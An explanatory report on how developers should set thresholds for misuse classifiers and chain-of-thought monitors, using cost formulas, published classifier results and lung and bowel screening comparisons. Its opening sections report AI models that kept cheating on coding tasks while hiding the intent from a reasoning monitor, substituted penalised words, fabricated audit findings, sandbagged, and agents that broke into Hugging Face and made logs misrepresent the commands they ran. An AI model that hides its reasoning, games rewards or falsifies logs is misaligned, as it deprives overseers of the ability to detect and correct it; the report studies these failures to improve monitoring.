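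### When flagged thoughts become training penalties

A developer may want to train a model to stop writing whatever sets off the classifier, but this can go wrong. In their March 2025 paper, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks that it could cheat on, and penalised it when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The penalty stopped some cheating at first, but with further training the model often kept cheating and no longer mentioned it.

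Later in 2025, Skaf and colleagues tested a simpler penalty, which punished models for using particular words in their reasoning. The models replaced the words with substitutes and kept reasoning the same way. They also used substitutes for similar words that the researchers had never penalised.

False alarms make this pressure worse, because on a harmless trace the model has no bad behaviour to give up. If a developer penalises every trace flagged by the running example's 200 checks, about 99.5% of the penalties fall on harmless traces, such as those in which the model describes a possible attack in order to block it. The model can avoid these penalties only by avoiding the subject or describing it differently, and neither makes it safer. If it learns to leave attacks out of its reasoning, it will probably also leave them out when it is helping an attacker.

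A smaller share of penalties is false if misbehaviour is common in training. If the model cheats on 10% of tasks, and the monitor catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 2% of the honest work, one penalty in six is false. Baker and colleagues found that even correct penalties taught the model to hide, so the problem can occur without false alarms.

Hidden reasoning matters most when nothing else reveals the misbehaviour. METR found that access to the reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which also shows in the code an agent writes. Brodsky (2026) likewise reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

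Agents may also hide misbehaviour simply because they expect someone to check. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model to show that stronger auditing leaves the remaining violations better hidden. They apply the model to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Those agents expected a check on how they had solved their tasks and looked for ways to defeat it. Some found ways to make a log appear to show different commands from the ones they had run.

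When a model shows less of its reasoning, penalties aren't necessarily the cause. According to the commentary *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra can keep incriminating statements out of its reasoning and is harder to monitor than earlier models. OpenAI attributes little or none of this to recurrent depth, a new technique used in the model. The commentary expresses doubt about OpenAI's account, and the cause remains unsettled.

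Rewards can also distort the monitors. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden faults. Under simple rewards for finding problems, it learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They switched to comparing pairs of investigations and made half of the training cases harmless, which kept false positives low. A developer who trains a monitor only on harmful cases could therefore create false alarms that later distort the training of the monitored model.

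### Weighing the costs against prevented harm

Anthropic defends broad safeguards by arguing that help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic and that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities unavailable elsewhere. The company launched the model with a crude biology classifier because perfecting one first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. People who used Fable 5 for other work got it that much sooner, while biologists could still use the weaker model.

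Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn cyberattack requests in an outside partner's test, even when the partner used 30 public techniques for evading safeguards. This is good evidence that the classifiers stop attempts like these, but not that each blocked attempt would otherwise have caused harm. Some attackers would have failed anyway, and others can reword the request or use another model.

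With 200 independent checks, the running example has 220 false alarms for each true one. If each false alarm takes 15 minutes of a user's time, users lose roughly 55 hours for each case of misuse caught. If only one caught case in 1,000 would have led to harm, users lose roughly 55,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work, for each harmful outcome prevented. That would be a small loss compared with an attack that could kill thousands of people, but a very large one compared with the theft of a single password.

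The hours lost to false alarms don't measure the value of the interrupted work. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI, and cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks such research may delay a treatment that would save lives. This loss is harder to see than the harm from an attack, because nobody knows which treatments would have come sooner.

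Most of the harm from false alarms falls on a small group of people whose work benefits everyone else. Both companies offer some of them more permissive access after verification. This can remove many false alarms without weakening the safeguards for other users, but it favours people at established institutions over independent researchers. OpenAI also does not let approved organisations using managed workspaces extend their access to customers. Developers still have to monitor verified accounts because they would be valuable to attackers.

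## Where to set the threshold

The developer has to decide how suspicious a trace must be before the system acts on it. The right threshold depends mainly on how rare misuse is and how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Suppose a trace has probability $p$ of being harmful. Stopping a harmless trace costs $C_{\text{false}}$, and letting a harmful one continue costs $C_{\text{miss}}$. The average cost of stopping is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and the average cost of continuing is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, so stopping is better when

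$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

The costs of a false alarm and a miss are both measured relative to the correct decision. Suppose an attack would do $1,000,000 of damage, but a blocked attacker succeeds by another route nine times out of ten. The miss then costs $100,000, because stopping the trace would have saved only that much on average. The average cost of a miss is also lower if the model would have abandoned some of its plans anyway.

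If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should stop any trace with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful. Very low precision can then be acceptable. With 200 independent checks, only 0.45% of the running example's alarms are true, but acting on all of them is much better than acting on none, because the 90 true alarms prevent 90 misses and the 19,800 false alarms do about as much harm as 20 misses.

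That comparison doesn't show that the threshold is in the best place. The rule applies to each trace separately, and an alarm that barely crosses the threshold is less likely to be true than the average alarm.

### The slope of the curve and net benefit

As the developer lowers the threshold, the detection rate $d$ and the false alarm rate $f$ both rise. With base rate $\pi$, the average cost per trace is

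$$\pi(1-d)\,C_{\text{miss}}+(1-\pi)f\,C_{\text{false}}.$$

The developer should keep lowering the threshold until the next small step adds as much cost in false alarms as it saves in misses. At that point, the slope of the curve that plots detection against false alarms is

$$\frac{\Delta d}{\Delta f}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

In the running example, where a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 9,999/1,000, or about 10. Raising the false alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the detection rate by at least 1 percentage point. The table applies the formula to the bell-curve classifier with an AUC of 0.99.

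| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best slope | Detection rate | False alarms per million traces | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9,999 | 12% | 4 | 74% |
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 1,200 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 83% | 9,500 | 0.86% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 95% | 50,000 | 0.19% |

In the third row, 0.86% of all alarms are true, but a trace that scores exactly at the threshold has only a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

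Medical researchers often compare tests by their net benefit, which subtracts the false alarms from the true ones after converting them to the same unit:

$$\text{net benefit}=\text{true alarms}-\text{false alarms}\times\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

They usually divide the result by the number of people tested. Per million traces, the running example gives:

| Policy | Miss costs 100 false alarms | Miss costs 1,000 | Miss costs 10,000 |
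|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop at the first alarm, 200 checks | −108 | 70 | 88 |
| Stop only if a second test agrees | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Stop every trace | −9,899 | −900 | 0 |

The second test removes about 19,400 false alarms and four or five true ones, so it is worth using unless one miss does more harm than about 4,300 false alarms. In that case, the developer should act on the first alarm despite its low precision.

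If a miss is more than 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, even an average trace is risky enough to stop, so the developer should allow only traces that the classifier rates as safer than average. Anthropic's decision to block almost all of biology when it launched Fable 5 resembles this policy.

### When a warning derails sound reasoning

False alarms and missed errors are easier to compare when both lead to the same kind of loss. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) measured the harm from both in wrong answers to maths problems. Four small open models solved the problems step by step, and Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each faulty solution. Theron cut the solution off after that step, added a tag stating either 10% or 95% confidence in the reasoning, and let the model continue. He did the same with sound solutions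 cut off at similar points.

The 10% tag signals a problem without identifying it. In one version of the test, the instructions also told the model to re-examine its earlier steps if its confidence that the solution was on track fell below 50%. The table compares the 10% tag with the 95% tag in that version.

| Model | Correct answers gained after an error | Correct answers lost on sound reasoning | Break-even precision |
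|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 points | 9.0 points | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 points | 5.8 points | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 points | 22.8 points | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 points | 11.0 points | 81.4% |

The last column is the precision a monitor needs before its warnings do more good than harm. It follows from the cost rule, where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the answers lost to warnings on sound reasoning and $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the answers gained from warnings after an error. If fewer than 59% of the warnings to Llama were correct, Llama would do better without them.

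Phi-4's low figure is uncertain because it comes from only 18 sound solutions, and the loss on them was not statistically significant. Without the instruction to re-examine earlier steps, the break-even precision ranged from 35.8% for Qwen to 67.3% for Mistral. The formula also assumes a single warning in exactly the right place. Theron calculates that a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per step would have a 23% chance of interrupting sound reasoning before an error at step six.

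These thresholds are far higher than the 0.1% in the misuse example because derailing a sound solution is about as bad as failing to repair a faulty one. Even a mild response can do a lot of harm. The warning didn't stop the model, but it made Llama lose almost a quarter of its correct answers when its reasoning was sound.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose

Cunningham and colleagues usually set a classifier's threshold at the score that flagged 0.1% of the WildChat conversations. Using the same flag rate makes classifiers easy to compare, but the rate can differ on live traffic. Two of their systems calibrated this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries.

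They set the first stage of their two-model cascade by detection instead, because its alarms only trigger a second test.

Readers can't tell from a flag rate alone how bad a developer considers a miss. For the bell-curve classifier, a 0.1% false alarm rate would be the best choice if a miss were about 90 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems far too low when the miss is help with a weapon, but it would be different for a classifier with a different curve.

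Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose thresholds that minimised a weighted average of error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2.

These weights give the false alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate, which leads to a slope of 10. This doesn't make one false alarm ten times as bad as one missed attack, because the weights apply to rates, and 1% of harmless traffic is far more prompts than 1% of attacks. If attacks were as rare as misuse in the running example, one miss would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

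The researchers gave security questions a low weight because they considered occasional false alarms on them acceptable. This weight affected only how they ranked the classifiers, since the data they used to choose thresholds contained no security questions.

They had earlier given misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. The table shows how the weighting affected the rolling-means probe.

| | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
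|---|---:|---:|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| False alarms, short security questions | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 26% | 39% |
| Missed attacks disguised by another model | 42% | 70% |

Kramár and colleagues raised the weight because they considered the miss rates at the lower weight extremely high. At the running example's base rate, the lower weight would avoid about 4,900 false alarms per million short prompts but miss eight more of the 100 attacks. It would be the better choice only if one missed attack were less harmful than about 600 false alarms.

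### Stricter rules in lung screening

Medical screening programmes have changed their thresholds and studied the effects, though their findings may not apply to reasoning traces. The National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), a large US study, gave current and former heavy smokers a CT scan every year. A scan counted as positive if it showed a nodule, a small spot in the lung, at least 4 mm across.

The American College of Radiology later introduced a stricter rule, Lung-RADS. AuntMinnie's *Lung-RADS cuts false positives in CT lung screening* (2015) reports that it raised the minimum nodule size for a positive first scan to an average diameter of 6 mm, or 20 mm for less solid nodules. On later scans, an existing nodule counts as positive only if it has grown. *Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial* (Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues, 2015) applied this rule to the trial's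 records.

| | NLST rule | Lung-RADS |
|---|---:|---:|
| False positive rate, first scan | 26.6% | 12.8% |
| Cancers detected, first scan | 93.5% | 84.9% |
| Precision, first scan | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| False positive rate, later scans | 21.8% | 5.3% |
| Cancers detected, later scans | 93.8% | 78.6% |
| Precision, later scans | 3.5% | 11% |

At these rates, Lung-RADS would have avoided about 3,600 false positives on first scans and missed about 25 more cancers. On later scans, it would have avoided about 8,000 false positives and missed about 60 more cancers. The stricter rule is therefore better if missing a cancer on one scan does less harm than roughly 130 to 145 false positives.

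That harm is uncertain because the next annual scan might catch a slow-growing cancer in time. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference between the rules. Pinsky told AuntMinnie that a radiologist who found a 5 mm nodule suspicious might round its size up to 6 mm.

A Dutch–Belgian trial, NELSON, measured the volume of nodules and had a middle category. *Stage- and histology-specific sensitivity for the detection of lung cancer* (de Nijs, ten Haaf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial referred people with nodules over 500 mm³ for further tests and rescanned those with nodules of 50 to 500 mm³ after three months. Only 2.6% of NELSON's results were positive, compared with 27.3% in the NLST. The paper uses a simulation to estimate how many cancers each trial's scans missed, including those that had not yet caused symptoms. For the earliest stage of adenocarcinoma, a common lung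 cancer, it estimates that NELSON detected 59% and the NLST 57%.

*To Screen or not to Screen* reports precision of 40.4% in NELSON and 3.8% in the NLST. One year after the first scan, NELSON detected 92.5% of cancers by the usual measure, which counts only misses found soon afterwards. The figure fell to 73.6% for the scan after a two-year gap.

NELSON seems to have avoided most false positives without missing more early cancers. This is partly because it measured nodules by volume, which is a better measurement than diameter. *Performance of volume and diameter thresholds in malignancy prediction of solid nodules* finds that using a cut-off of 80 mm³ instead of a 5 mm diameter would let an additional 20% of participants wait for the next screening round, and negative results would be equally reliable.

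But much of the improvement depends on what counts as a positive result. *Effects of low dose computed tomography (LDCT) on lung cancer screening* counts every abnormal first scan as positive, which gives a false positive rate of 22.8% for NELSON and 26.3% for the NLST. NELSON found nearly as many harmless abnormalities as the NLST, but usually followed them up with another scan instead of a referral.

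### Bowel screening and the supply of colonoscopies

Bowel screening programmes that measure blood in stool often set their cut-off based on how many colonoscopies hospitals can provide. European cut-offs ranged from 6 to 180 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool, according to *Colorectal Cancer Screening within Colonoscopy Capacity Constraints*.

The Netherlands started screening in 2014 with a cut-off of 15 and raised it to 47 halfway through the year. *Socioeconomic differences in participation and diagnostic yield* explains that more people took part and tested positive than expected, and that precision was lower than expected.

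England's screening programme, by contrast, is lowering its cut-off from 120 to 80 (UK National Screening Committee, 2026). NHS England (2026) expects 35% more screening colonoscopies as a result, and RCGP, the professional body for British family doctors, expects the change to reveal 663 more cancers. The committee considers 20 the best cut-off, according to Cancer Research UK, but recommends approaching it gradually because capacity is limited. Even the change to 80 will not reach all of England until March 2028.

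An English pilot study of bowel cancer screening shows why a developer should look at the alarms nearest the threshold. *Impact of changes to the interscreening interval and faecal immunochemical test threshold* estimates that a cut-off of 120 leads to 16,092 colonoscopies, which find 1,142 cancers, while a cut-off of 150 leads to 13,495, which find 1,119. At 120, doctors find one cancer for every 14 colonoscopies on average. But the 2,597 extra colonoscopies at the lower cut-off find only 23 more cancers, or one for every 113.

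The same study compares two ways of avoiding a third of colonoscopies. Raising the cut-off to 180 would reduce the number of cancers found by 6%, while testing every three years instead of two would reduce it by about 20%. The two options differ less in deaths prevented, which would fall by 21% with the higher cut-off and 28% with the longer interval. A developer who counts only detected cases could likewise underestimate the harm from raising a classifier's threshold.

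Raising a cut-off can also lose many true positives for little gain in precision. In British Columbia, Shahidi, Gentile and colleagues (2016) calculated in *Correlating Quantitative Fecal Immunochemical Test Results with Neoplastic Findings on Colonoscopy* that doubling a fecal immunochemical test's cut-off from 10 to 20 would increase precision for cancer by only 1.5% and miss 13.6% of the cancers found at the lower cut-off.

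During the pandemic, when colonoscopies were scarce, Dutch researchers modelled temporarily raising the screening threshold from 47 to 70. *Modelling optimal use of temporarily restricted colonoscopy capacity* projects 25,100 fewer colonoscopies over three years, but 900 more cancers and 400 more deaths by 2050.

A developer with few reviewers faces the same pressure. If it raises the threshold until its staff can handle the alarms, the weight it gives to a miss depends on its staffing level. The UK committee states which cut-off it would prefer if it had enough capacity. A developer could likewise record both the threshold it would choose based on the estimated harm of misses and false alarms, and the one its staff can handle. Comparing the two would show how much misuse it misses for lack of reviewers.

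### An alarm budget or a detection target

Some developers may prefer to fix the false alarm rate, and others the detection rate. Fixing the false alarm rate limits interruptions for users and keeps the review queue manageable. The rate is also easy to check, because harmless traffic is plentiful. Developers worried about rare catastrophes may fix the detection rate instead, since one miss could do more harm than years of false alarms.

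The two policies fail differently when attackers change their methods. With a false alarm budget of 0.05%, the bell-curve classifier catches 50% of misuse and raises 500 false alarms per million traces. If a new attack lowers the scores of harmful traces by one standard deviation, detection falls to 16%. False alarms stay at 500, so the drop is hard to see in the alarm count.

With a detection target of 90%, the same classifier starts with 22,000 false alarms per million traces. To keep catching 90% after the new attack appears, the developer would have to lower the threshold, which would increase false alarms to about 157,000 per million. The developer must also find examples of the new attack to know that detection has fallen, because a 90% detection rate on earlier attacks doesn't guarantee the same rate on new ones.

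A budget for all flags is riskier than a budget for false alarms. If the system adjusts its threshold to keep the total number of flags constant, a wave of real attacks will use up the budget and raise the threshold just when misuse is most common. Under the cost rule, the threshold should fall instead, because the base rate is higher.

The rule for weighing misses against false alarms would settle the disagreement if its inputs were known, but nobody can measure them for the worst harms. Suppose one trace in 10 million comes from a user seeking help with a nerve agent, and a miss is as bad as a million false alarms. The best slope is again about 10, because the harm is 1,000 times rarer than misuse in the running example and 1,000 times as bad. With the bell-curve classifier, there would be about 115,000 false alarms for each true one. If the real base rate were ten times lower, the detection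 rate at the best threshold would fall from 83% to 60%. The developer might see no true case for years and never learn which base rate was right.

A false alarm budget seems better for common, moderate harms, since a developer can measure its effects and correct mistakes. For catastrophic harms, a detection target makes more sense at the first stage, with later tests to limit the alarms that reach users. Anthropic's two-model cascade combines the two this way.

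### Separate thresholds for logging, review and blocking

A developer can set a different threshold for each response. As in NELSON, it can respond mildly to moderate suspicion and strongly to high suspicion. The cost rule then applies to each step up, using the extra cost and benefit compared with the next milder response.

In this invented example, a false alarm causes a loss of 0.1 units if the system only logs the trace, 10 if a person reviews it and 100 if the system blocks it. On a harmful trace, logging prevents a loss of 1,000 units, review 6,000 and blocking 10,000. The last two columns use the bell-curve classifier.

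| Response | Extra cost if harmless | Extra benefit if harmful | Lowest probability of misuse | Misuse that gets at least this response | Harmless traces that do, per million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Log | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 95% | 50,000 |
| Review | 9.9 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 77% | 5,300 |
| Block | 90 | 4,000 | 2.2% | 50% | 500 |

The developer blocks only 500 harmless traces per million, as it would under a strict alarm budget, but still records 95% of misuse. With a single threshold for blocking, it would have to block 50,000 harmless traces per million to catch that much.

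The conflict remains for the 45% of misuse that the system logs or reviews but doesn't block. Review helps if the harm develops slowly, such as when an attacker needs several sessions to write malware. Review comes too late if the trace has already given the user a complete recipe. The shortage of staff is also a problem at the review threshold. If each alarm takes ten minutes and each reviewer spends six hours a day on alarms, a service with a million traces a day would need about 150 reviewers.

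It also helps to set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, since more severe harms justify lower thresholds. Help with a nerve agent, for example, justifies a lower threshold than an equally common attempt to steal one password. But users are affected by the combined false alarms from all the classifiers. Ten classifiers that are each limited to interrupting 0.05% of harmless traces could together interrupt nearly 0.5% of them.

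A low threshold for the worst harms also causes the most false alarms for legitimate users such as virologists. A developer can set a higher threshold for verified accounts, but someone who steals one could then do more damage, so the developer again has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss.
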